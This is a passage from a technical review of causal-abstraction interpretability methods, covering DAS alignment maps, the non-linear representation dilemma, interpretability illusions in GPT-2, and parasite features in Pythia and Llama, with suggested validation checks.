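Subtracting the same terms in reverse order undoes the layer, so the map is invertible however complicated $F$ and $G$ are. Adding layers or widening $F$ and $G$ makes the map more flexible.

The first experiment used hierarchical equality and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons that was over 99% accurate. Each map was trained on 1.28 million swaps and tested on 10,000 new ones. Linear maps gave the same pattern as the first DAS experiments, with high scores in layer 1 and much lower scores in layer 3. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the program with both equalities and the one with only the left equality scored close to 100% in every layer. The low linear scores in layer 3 had suggested that the network had already combined its two comparisons by then. The RevNet may have found the separate comparisons there in a non-linear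 form, or it may have recomputed them from what was left of the input, and the score is the same in both cases.

The results for untrained networks suggest that recomputation is a real possibility. An untrained network has random weights, so it has learned no program and its answers are no better than chance. Yet the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% on such a network for the program with both equalities. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps reached high IIA.

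Only the program that carries forward just the first object's identity stayed near 50% accuracy in the trained network under all three kinds of map, although the theorem gives reason to expect a perfect map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the RevNet's limited capacity. The RevNet could memorize a small set of swaps, reaching over 99% when trained and tested on the same 1,000, but when trained on 1.28 million it did not exceed 55% even on its training data.

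Information about the objects' identity was still there in principle, since 1.28 million random inputs never produced the same activations twice. But the network had compressed it into very small differences between activations, while keeping the equalities well separated. In layer 3, the activations for the closest inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, while those for the closest inputs that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart, or 45 times as far. In the raw inputs, the corresponding ratio was only about 2. Early in training, before the network had compressed the identity information this much, flexible maps did partly match the identity program, mainly in layer 3. So when a map of limited capacity fails to match this program, the failure reflects a real property of the network, even though an unlimited map would succeed.

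### Language models that cannot do the task

The second set of experiments used indirect object identification (IOI), a common test task for interpretability methods. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The program has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. If we swap in the value from a sentence with the other order, the program names the other person in the base sentence. Sutter and colleagues scored only the choice between the two names, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

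One experiment used the Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and swapped half the dimensions at the middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task. With a RevNet as the alignment map, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for the untrained version of every size. The RevNet also matched the program to the trained 31M and 70M models, which fail at the task, though less accurately than to their untrained versions.

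The public checkpoints of the 410M model made it possible to follow the scores through training. The model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA for the 410M model during training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's accuracy, and is nearly perfect only at the end |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect later in training |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Nearly perfect for the most part, with a dip at step 1,000 |
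| RevNet, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every step, including before training |

Someone who had used only the eight-layer map would have "found" the program thousands of steps before the model could do the task.

These maps are hard to train, so a low score may only mean that the map was poorly trained. For the untrained 31M model, the map's training loss stayed flat until about step 6,000 and then fell suddenly, so a researcher who had stopped earlier would have reported a failure. In a repeat with five differently seeded 410M models, one model learned the task, but no map matched it to the program. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had not trained the map well enough. With a flexible map, a low score is therefore weak evidence about whether a network runs a program, and so is a high score.

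They call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow every map, they will find any program in any network. Between these extremes, nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity in the map a given gain in accuracy justifies.

### Networks built to run a known program

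Whether linear maps make the right distinctions is hard to test on ordinary networks, because nobody knows which program those networks run. Sutter and colleagues got around this by training networks to run a chosen program. The task uses three equalities, $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, between pairs of objects, and two programs solve it:

$$\text{And-Or-And: } (e_1 \text{ AND } e_2) \text{ OR } (e_2 \text{ AND } e_3) \qquad \text{And-Or: } e_2 \text{ AND } (e_1 \text{ OR } e_3)$$

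The first program stores the two results in brackets. The second stores $e_2$ and the result in brackets. They trained one network on swaps for each program, the way Geiger and colleagues had repaired the small AND network, so that the chosen variables had their own neurons in layer 2. Then they froze both networks and fitted maps for both programs. The test swaps should change the output half the time, so swaps that do nothing would score 50%.

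| Network trained to run | Linear map, right program | Linear map, wrong program | RevNet, either program |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| And-Or | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

The linear map identified the right program both times, while the RevNet could not distinguish the two. This is the most direct evidence that restricting the map helps, but it comes from a favourable case, because training placed the variables in separate neurons, where a linear map can easily find them. A network that stored its variables non-linearly might have given the opposite result. The 75% also shows that a wrong program can score well above the floor even with a linear map.

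### Does a learned map have to generalize?

An obvious reply to the theorem is that a lookup table is an extreme form of overfitting and is no help with inputs it doesn't contain. Perhaps the problem would disappear if researchers always tested their maps on new inputs.

Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem proves only that a map exists, and one of their experiments supports the reply. In the main IOI experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the program to the untrained 410M model. For the trained model, the RevNet still scored 100%, and the linear map scored reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had evidently learned something about particular names.

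The reply is less convincing for hierarchical equality. Every object in that task is a vector of random numbers, so the test swaps always involved objects that were not in the map's training data. Maps for untrained networks still reached over 80% accuracy. A RevNet trained on a million examples can apparently learn to compare two vectors, and the comparison also works on new vectors because equality is a simple rule. A map that has learned part of the program will therefore pass a test on new inputs, even though the same test exposes a map that memorizes.

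### What a linear map cannot do

Linear maps have a justification that doesn't depend on how networks store information. If $R$ is the rotation and $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates, we can rewrite the DAS swap as

$$h' = h_b + P\,(h_s - h_b), \qquad P = R^{-1} D R$$

The swap subtracts the base's activations from the source's, keeps the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace, and adds that part to the base's activations. It cannot apply a rule whose effect depends on what else the base contains, so if the program requires such a rule, the rest of the network has to apply it.

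No rotation could make $M^*$ pass. When $D_2$ is 0 in both base and source, swapping $B_1$ should raise the output from 0 to 1, whether $D_1$ goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The differences $h_s - h_b$ in these two cases are negatives of each other, so a linear swap that raises $D_2$ in one case lowers it in the other.

Geiger and colleagues describe further reasons to expect linear structure. The idea that neural networks store concepts linearly goes back to Smolensky's work in the 1980s, and researchers have since used linear methods successfully to study arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and syntax in language models. Neuroscientists often assume something similar, reasoning that later parts of a system can easily read out information that is linearly available. But much of this research assumed linearity from the outset, so while its successes show that linear variables are common,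 they don't establish how much the methods missed.

A linear map also becomes less restrictive as networks get wider. Choosing a subspace of $k$ dimensions out of $d$ means fixing $k(d - k)$ numbers. That is 64 numbers for 8 of 16 dimensions, but 262,144 for 512 of 1,024, as in the 410M Pythia model. The linear maps for that model sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suggested that a linear map may partly learn the task too. Linear maps can still produce parasite features.

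### Variables that a linear map would miss

The clearest non-linear case comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Csordás and colleagues trained some to repeat sequences and found what they call *onion representations*, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the symbol's position. If the same symbol occurs in two positions, their vectors lie on the same line, one much longer than the other. A linear swap cannot replace one without disturbing the other, so DAS would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't store the positions separately.

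Other examples are less decisive. Nanda and colleagues found that a GPT model trained on the board game Othello stores the board linearly, in terms of whether each piece belongs to the current player. Researchers had earlier thought the storage was non-linear because they tested whether each piece was black or white. Language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A single dimension cannot capture a circle, but a linear map can select the plane containing the circle and swap both dimensions together.

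As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model shown to represent a causal variable non-linearly. This supports linear maps as the default for language models. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had searched for non-linear variables with methods that could reliably tell them apart from computation done by the map itself, but the dilemma is that such methods are lacking. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for IOI because the linear scores followed the 410M model's performance so closely, but they say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

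### Changes that keep a variable intact

Whether a map keeps the program variables separate may be a slightly better question than whether it is linear. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from activations already divided into blocks, one for each program variable. They find that an invertible re-description is certain to preserve every program built on those blocks if it transforms each block separately, in any invertible way (linear or not), and then perhaps reorders the coordinates. Any other invertible re-description destroys at least one such program.

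Their counterexample has two true-or-false variables, each its own block. Re-describe $(x_1, x_2)$ as

$$(y_1, y_2) = (x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2,\; x_2)$$

In the original description, one can set $x_1$ to 0 regardless of $x_2$. Because $0 \text{ XOR } x_2 = x_2$, the same operation in the new description copies $y_2$ into $y_1$, so the value written depends on the other variable. The translation of $M^*$ has the same form, because it replaces $D_2$ with whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal.

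This result implies that if a researcher finds a block with a linear map and then transforms its contents non-linearly, the IIA cannot change. A swap applies the transformation to the source's block and then undoes it, so the network receives the same activations as before. If a RevNet scores higher than the best linear map with blocks of the same size, it must therefore have divided the activations differently, by mixing coordinates that the linear map kept apart.

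Mixing is sometimes necessary or harmless. An onion representation requires it, because no linear division keeps the positions separate. Zaghw and colleagues also give an example in which mixing is harmless for one particular program. Two blocks hold $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_3, x_4)$, and the program uses only $x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2$ and $x_3 \text{ XOR } x_4$. Combining $x_3$ by XOR with both $x_1$ and $x_2$ mixes the blocks, but $x_3$ cancels out when the program computes the XOR of the first block. So when a RevNet outperforms a linear map, a researcher knows where to look for an explanation, but still has to find out whether the network already had the new division or the map created it.

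The theorem also assumes that the blocks and the program are given. Zaghw and colleagues illustrated it with autoencoders, which compress data into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. They edited a block in one autoencoder and transferred the edit to four others using maps fitted within blocks. The normalized error after the edit was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstructing unedited data. But they had designed the autoencoders to match the process that generated the data. They also used labelled examples to identify the blocks, whereas finding the right blocks is most of the problem for a language model.

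### Four checks on a fitted map

The first check is a *random-network baseline*. The researcher takes an untrained copy of the network and fits the same kind of map at the same site, using the same training data. If the untrained copy also scores 100%, the original score is no evidence of a learned program. If it scores near the floor, the original score depends on something the network learned, though not necessarily on the hypothesised program.

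Training can make a network harder to map, as it did for the 31M and 70M Pythia models, so subtracting the baseline does not isolate the network's contribution. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of these small models end up crowded into a few directions, where a map cannot easily use them. Checkpoints from early in training are a useful second baseline because they have learned a good deal about language but not yet the task.

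*Control tasks* measure memorization more directly. Hewitt and Liang proposed them in 2019 for probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from activations. The researcher replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones and trains the same probe again. *Selectivity* is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts's CausalGym (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks, extended the approach to interventions.

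For IOI, a control task might assign "heads" or "tails" to every name at random. The made-up program would store the label of the person who gives the object, then output the first person's name if the label is heads and the second person's if it is tails. Storing these labels wouldn't help any network do its task, so any success above the floor comes from the map. The test has to use names from the map's training data, because a new name's label can't be predicted. A map that works as a lookup table would do equally well on the real and the made-up program, so its selectivity would be zero.

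High selectivity rules out memorization as the main explanation, but the map may still supply a simple step of the program. For example, a map that could only compare $D_1$ with $D_2$ would fit $M^*$ perfectly. Its selectivity would be high because $D_1$ and $D_2$ have only four combinations of values, too few for the map to memorize arbitrary labels for the 16 inputs. A random-network baseline would not detect this either, since an untrained circuit would rarely contain $D_1$ and $D_2$, the two comparisons the map needs.

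The third check is to test the map on *held-out inputs*. The IOI experiment shows that how these inputs are chosen matters more than how many there are. The researcher should hold back whatever a map could memorize, such as names, objects or sentence templates. This check still misses a map that has learned a general rule.

The fourth check is to plot *accuracy against map complexity*, from plain neurons through linear maps to RevNets of increasing size, for both the trained network and an untrained copy. A program has much better support if it reaches a high score with a linear map in the trained network but needs eight RevNet layers in the untrained copy than if it needs eight layers in both. For $M^*$, the plot would show a jump to 100% when the map becomes able to compare two values, which strongly suggests that the map is making the comparison.

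The plot doesn't show how much complexity is too much, and the answer may depend on whether one measures complexity by layers, width or parameters. Researchers have debated the same question about probes. Some proposed measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe along with its errors, and others proposed reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Sutter and colleagues consider that debate unresolved.

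Networks trained to run a known program can partly solve this problem. A researcher who wants to distinguish P from Q can train some copies of an architecture to run P and others to run Q, then find the most flexible map that can still be used to distinguish them. If a more flexible map gave the original network a high score for P, that score would not be evidence against Q. This calibration depends on how closely the copies resemble the original, and a network trained on swaps may store its variables more neatly than one trained only on the task.

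## Checking that the swap uses a pathway the network uses

A linear alignment map cannot carry out a rule that the network lacks, but it can join two parts of a network that have nothing to do with each other. The simplest case is a swap along a single direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, the swap changes the base's activations to

$$h' = h_b + \big(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, v$$

The swap uses $v$ both to measure how the source differs from the base and to set the direction in which the activations move. For the swap to work, the two inputs must differ along $v$, and a shift along $v$ must change the output. But one component of $v$ can account for the difference between the inputs while another accounts for the effect on the output, even if the network never connects the two.

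### A direction made of two unrelated halves

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three neurons:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ contributes to the output. The neuron $h_1$ also holds $x$, but it is *disconnected*, because nothing later depends on it. The neuron $h_2$ is *dormant*, because it is 0 for every input, although a nonzero value could affect the output.

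Suppose a researcher looks for $x$ in the first two neurons, using a base input with $x = 1$ and a source input with $x = -1$. These neurons hold (1, 0) on the base and (−1, 0) on the source. If they really carried $x$, replacing their base values with their source values would change the output from 1 to −1.

| What the researcher swaps | $(h_1, h_2)$ afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
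| $h_1$ alone | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| $h_2$ alone | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both neurons | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| The diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, −1) | −1 |

Source minus base is (−2, 0). The component of this difference along the diagonal is $-\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds (−1, −1) to the base. The dormant neuron is now −1, and the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, as predicted. The same happens for every base and source, so IIA is 100%, even though swapping the full values of both neurons would not change the output.

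If $v$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with the disconnected direction, the swap shifts $h_2$ by $\cos\alpha \sin\alpha$ times the difference in $h_1$. This factor is largest, at one half, when $v$ mixes the two neurons equally. Here a difference of 2 in $h_1$ shifted $h_2$ by 1, and the output weight of 2 turned that into a change of 2 in the output.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Language models contain many places where this could happen. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its results to it. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden neurons. A matrix compresses their activations to 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream. The hidden activations can therefore change along at least 2,304 dimensions, the matrix's *null space*, without affecting anything later.

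Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on IOI, the task of choosing which of two people to name. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

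Makelov and colleagues used DAS to fit one direction for name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the preference disappears on average, and a larger reduction means it reverses. They then split each direction into a connected and a disconnected part and repeated the swap along each part.

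| What they swapped | MLP: preference reduced by | MLP: IIA | Stream: preference reduced by | Stream: IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the site | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP results follow the same pattern as the small network. Swapping one direction in the MLP has a substantial effect, but replacing the whole MLP activation does not shift the output as intended, and most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. In the residual stream, the connected part alone produces almost all of the effect.

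The split is less exact in the stream, because the later heads together use all of it. Makelov and colleagues treated only the 192 dimensions used by the three main name-copying heads as connected. They also calculated, without fitting to the output, which direction in the stream most shifts these heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence that DAS found something in the stream that the model uses.

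Testing on new inputs doesn't reveal that the MLP direction is false. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates, so the direction's effect wasn't just overfitting to the training data. Giving DAS 100 dimensions instead of one raised the effect in the MLP to 62% and IIA to 13%.

In the most telling control, the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, and DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. The result evidently depends on where the MLP is in the network, not on what it has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect the same in any MLP between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP computes its hidden activations from the stream, so they will differ with the variable, and its output matrix can push the stream in almost any direction.

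They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. For pairs of facts, they could fit an MLP direction that changed the model's answer, for example making it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The connected part of that direction alone had almost no effect, and neither did replacing the whole MLP.

This may explain why, as Hase and colleagues found, researchers can change a fact in a model by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a standard type of edit was nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. When Makelov and colleagues removed that direction's disconnected part, the intervention's score for producing the new fact fell below 0.001, out of a maximum of 1.

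### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for these results. They argue mainly that the directions in which a network's activations vary across inputs need not be orthogonal to the next layer's null space, so a faithful direction can have a large disconnected part. An ordinary swap of a whole site also harmlessly copies whatever is in the null space.

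They illustrate this with $h_3$ in the three-neuron network, which both sides accept as the neuron that carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the connected part of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). For the base and source above, a swap along the connected part changes the output only from 1 to 0.6, one fifth of the full effect. By the test used to call the MLP direction an illusion, $h_3$ would be an illusion too.

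But this counterexample depends on the vector's length. The connected part is shorter than 1, so the swap moves the activations too little. If we stretch the connected part to length 1, the output becomes −1 and $h_3$ passes, although Wu and colleagues expected stretching to make the result worse. The false diagonal's connected part points the same way, so the false diagonal also passes. The network has only one output and therefore only one connected direction, so the check cannot separate true from false in this network. In GPT-2's MLP, the connected part has up to 768 dimensions, and the check is informative.

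The reply makes a stronger argument about the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the axes of the three-neuron network so that one runs along the diagonal, that axis carries $x$ from input to output, and the other two are the disconnected and dormant pair. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the calculation $x - x + x$, which copies $x$ in two ways. On this reading, GPT-2's MLP contains two subspaces that push the answer in opposite directions and normally cancel, and DAS has found one of them.

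Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small network and that cancellation is possible in a large one. They think cancellation is unlikely because the same directions appear when the weights are random, and because every MLP between two communicating parts would have to contain such a pair. Changing coordinates to make the MLP direction look natural would also mix the MLP's neurons with the stream that bypasses them.

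The two groups also disagree about whether there was an effect to explain. Wu and colleagues treat an IIA of 4.2% as finding no effect, since GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. They point out that a reduced preference for the right name can be trivial. If its probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has halved, but the model still gives the same answer.

The 46.7% reduction in this experiment was not trivial, because it took GPT-2's preference for the right name from about 33 to 1 down to roughly 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues' own results also show that a part of the network can matter and still have a low IIA. In layer 8, leaving out heads 6 and 10 lowered IIA the most, in agreement with Wang and colleagues, but IIA was 0% for head 6 alone and less than 20% for the two heads together.

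Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the swap only had to produce the source's answer, as the trivial model for addition does.

Makelov and colleagues describe a real mechanism, and their random-weight control is hard to dismiss. But their best result in the MLP was 13%, so they had not shown that the mechanism can produce a high IIA on new inputs in a language model. Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part is not a fault in itself. The test is whether the swap still works without that part. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes harmless changes within a null space from changes that activate hidden pathways.

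### A gender neuron that controls verbs

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can also join two directions that the network does use, but for different purposes, so the null space is not essential. The research group overlaps with the one that proved the theorem on unrestricted maps.

They begin with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the key is", "the keys are"). They suppose that some direction in one of its layers controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They then add a neuron to that layer, with activation −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

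A researcher then tests an absurd program in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the man is" and "the woman are". An alignment map can select the direction at 45° between the new gender neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Replacing the value along this direction in a sentence about a man with the value from a sentence about a woman pushes the verb towards the plural. The network then appears to contain one of the program's variables, although the gender neuron has no effect on the output.

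A real model's activations already differ with the subject's gender, because the model later has to choose between "he" and "she", so no one needs to add such a neuron. The model also regularly uses the direction that controls the verb, whereas the neuron in the earlier example was dormant.

### When a linear map can make the connection

Sutter and colleagues consider programs with one true-or-false variable, $f(x)$, and an output $g(x, f(x))$. In the gender program, $f$ is 1 when the subject is feminine, and $g$ then gives a plural verb. They define two kinds of direction, both of length 1, with zero midway between the groups.

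- A *discriminative direction* $\psi_D$ separates the inputs. For some $\delta_D > 0$, the activations satisfy $\psi_D \cdot h > \delta_D$ whenever $f(x) = 1$, and $\psi_D \cdot h < -\delta_D$ whenever $f(x) = 0$.
- A *steering direction* $\psi_S$ controls the output. For some $\delta_S > 0$, the network outputs $g(x, 1)$ whenever $\psi_S \cdot h > \delta_S$, and $g(x, 0)$ whenever $\psi_S \cdot h < -\delta_S$.

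An alignment map has found a *parasite feature* if it uses differences along $\psi_D$ to shift the activations along $\psi_S$, even though the two directions are causally unrelated in the network.

Their theorem has three conditions: a steering direction exists, a discriminative direction exists, and the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated groups. The third condition requires that the two directions are not parallel and that

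$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S}{2\,\delta_D}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance, along $\psi_S$, between any input's activations and a steering threshold, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest distance from zero along $\psi_S$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference along $\psi_D$ between two inputs with the same value of $f$. If all three conditions hold, then by the theorem, some invertible linear map makes the program an exact abstraction of the network.

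The way the map works helps explain the inequality. Unlike a rotation, a general linear map can measure the difference along one direction and shift the activations along another by any multiple of that difference. If each unit of difference along $\psi_D$ causes a shift of $k$ units along $\psi_S$, then $k$ has to satisfy two conditions.

- If base and source have different values of $f$, they differ by more than $2\delta_D$. The shift must take even the most distant activations past the opposite threshold, so $2\delta_D k$ must be at least $\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S$.
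- If they have the same value, the shift must not cross a threshold, so $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}\, k$ must be less than $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$.

The third condition is that some $k$ satisfies both. For example, let $\delta_D = 3$, $\delta_S = 1$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}} = 1$, and let all activations lie between 2 and 3 units from zero along $\psi_S$, on either side. Then $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}} = 1$ and $\varepsilon_{\max} = 3$, and any $k$ between 0.67 and 1 works. With $k = 0.8$, a swap between the groups moves activations from −3 to beyond 1.8, past the threshold at 1. A swap within a group moves them by at most 0.8, so activations at 2 stay above 1.2.

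The proof also assumes, beyond the three conditions, that the network already gives the program's answers on ordinary inputs. When base and source are the same sentence, a swap changes nothing under any map, so a model that continues "the woman" with "is" fails the gender program on those swaps. The construction explains how gender can be made to change the verb, but it cannot make the gender program an exact abstraction of a competent English model. For a program that solves the network's actual task, such as correct addition, the assumption holds and the theorem applies in full.

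Rotations need stricter conditions because they must measure and move along the same direction, and cannot amplify the shift:

$$\delta_D > \varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{spread}} + \varepsilon^{S}_{\text{spread}} < 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$$

where $\varepsilon^{S}_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference along $\psi_S$ between inputs with the same value of $f$. The example above fails, because 3 is less than 4. The reason is the factor of one half from the three-neuron network. However many dimensions a researcher swaps with a rotation, the shift along a direction in which base and source don't differ is at most half the distance between them. A rotation can therefore still produce a parasite feature, but only if the groups are far apart compared with the shift that changes the output. These conditions are sufficient and not necessary, so a network that fails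 them isn't guaranteed to be safe.

### Gender and verb number in Pythia-1B

Sutter and colleagues used maps slightly more general than the rotations in standard DAS. Their map rotates all the activations, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The swap replaces the first of these two. They know of no earlier work that used exactly this type of map, although other researchers have used more general linear ones. Limiting the second step to two dimensions also let them plot the result.

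They first tried the gender program on Pythia-1B, which handles both gender and number well. They fitted maps at the last token of the subject, using 400 sentence pairs for training and 50 for testing. Because many verbs can follow a subject, they measured how far a swap shifted the odds between singular and plural instead of counting correct answers.

The richer map had a strong effect in many layers, and the strongest in layer 4. Plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect, though not a negligible one. In Qwen2-1.5B, at the best layer for each map, a swap multiplied the odds of the program's verb form by about 17 with the richer map and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the figure was about 12 for both. Restricting the map to rotations weakened the false connection in two of the three models and made no clear difference in GPT-2 Medium.

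To see how the map worked in Pythia, Sutter and colleagues moved test sentences to points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the verb changed at each point. The unaltered sentences formed two groups, masculine and feminine, separated along one diagonal. Both groups lay in a region where the output stayed the same. Along the other diagonal, one region produced singular verbs and another produced plural verbs. A swap moves a sentence out of its group and into one of these two regions, where no unaltered sentence lies.

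For comparison, they fitted the same kind of map to a variable the model should actually use, the number of the subject. In the best layer, layer 2, a swap multiplied the odds by about 74. The plane also looked different, because singular subjects already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produced plural ones. The direction that separated the inputs could therefore also be the one that changed the output.

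Anyone who draws such a plane for a new variable should also draw one for a familiar variable in the same model, because a strange picture might be an artefact of the map or the plotting. If the subspace has more than two dimensions, a suitable plane is the one that contains both the direction along which the map measures differences and the direction in which it moves the activations.

### The carry in two-digit addition

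Finding the gender program does little harm because nobody would seriously propose it. The second experiment, however, concerned a variable that researchers had proposed. The MIB benchmark includes two-digit addition and a program that adds the way children learn to at school. It adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and increases the tens by one if the ones came to more than 9. The experiment's true-or-false variable is whether this carry happens.

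For example, the base could be 27 + 64 = 91 and the source 18 + 11 = 29. The base has a carry and the source does not, so replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the network's answer to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of these sums right, but the benchmark's rotation-based maps could not find the carry in the model.

Sutter and colleagues fitted their richer map at the last token of the prompt on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. It produced the predicted answers with high accuracy, most reliably in layer 20. From this score alone, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that the carry was already present in the network and that rotations were too limited to find it.

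The plane for layer 20 suggests otherwise, because it resembles the one for gender. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, in a region where the answer stayed the same. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay along the other diagonal.

They then removed the plane from the activations altogether (an *ablation*) and let the network continue.

| What they removed in layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
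|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane that the map had found | 98.8% |
| A random plane, average of 10 trials | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

If the ones digits are evenly spread, 45% of sums need a carry. A network that lost its only record of the carry and then never carried would get all of those wrong. A drop of 0.3 points is therefore strong evidence that Llama doesn't depend on this plane to add, though the plane may play a very small part. It isn't proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It also doesn't show whether Llama stores the carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

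The same check is impossible for the gender program because Pythia never makes verbs agree with gender, so there is no performance to lose.

### Asking the map for something absurd

Sutter and colleagues next kept the carry as the input variable but changed its effect on the answer. Instead of raising or lowering the answer by 10, a swap had to change it by a set whole number from 1 to 9. The map scored at least 96.6% for every amount, even though no sensible method of addition has a variable that depends on the carry and changes the total by, for example, 3.

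They take this as a further sign that the match for 10 is parasitic. More precisely, it removes most of the support that the high score gave to the carry. If the map succeeds whatever the carry is supposed to do, its success at 10 can't show that the network connects the carry with 10. That success doesn't count against the connection either, because a flexible enough map would also succeed in a network that made the connection. The evidence against the connection comes from the ablation and the plane.

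They found the same weakness in an unrelated task. Llama read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is" and had to continue with "positive" or "negative". The absurd program ignored the adjectives and answered "positive" if the subject was entertainment and "negative" if it was food. On average, a swap between the two topics in layer 22 made the program's answer 37 times as likely relative to the other answer. All the nouns and adjectives in the test were new.

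A control task with arbitrary labels would probably have missed these cases, as it would miss $M^*$, because the map has little capacity to memorize them. An absurd program is a harder control because its input variable is real, the network can produce its output, and only the link between them is invented.

The absurd program needs the same treatment as any rival program, including the same proportion of swaps that should change the output. Several absurd programs are better than one, with some changing only the program's output rule and others only its input variable. If a map fits the proposed program far better than all of them, the fit reflects something specific to that program. If the scores are close, a plain rotation is the obvious next test, since it has less freedom to join directions.

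### What makes two directions unrelated?

The definition of a parasite feature depends on the two directions being "causally unrelated", a term Sutter and colleagues acknowledge using informally. They suggest that either of two conditions should generally be enough. One is that the directions concern unrelated properties in the training data, as a subject's gender and a verb's number do. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output.

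The first condition settles the gender case fairly well, but it doesn't help with the carry, because a carry does add 10 in arithmetic. The case against the carry therefore depends on how Llama works in layer 20. One ordinary explanation for the difference between the two groups could be that the model used the carry in an earlier layer and a record of it remains in layer 20.

There are good reasons not to settle the matter by measuring the angle between the directions. The directions are at right angles in the planes for gender and the carry, but not in the plane for subject number. Sutter and colleagues treat a right angle as one sign of independence, but they do not require it.

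A network can connect directions that are at right angles. In the three-neuron network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are at right angles and unrelated. If a later layer added $h_1$ to $h_2$ before computing the output, $h_1$ would affect the answer, but the angle at this site would be the same. Directions can also overlap by chance, without the network ever using one to set the other. Angles also depend on the coordinates. A linear map that stretches the plane can turn a right angle into any other angle between 0° and 180° without changing anything in the network, and the maps in these experiments do stretch it.

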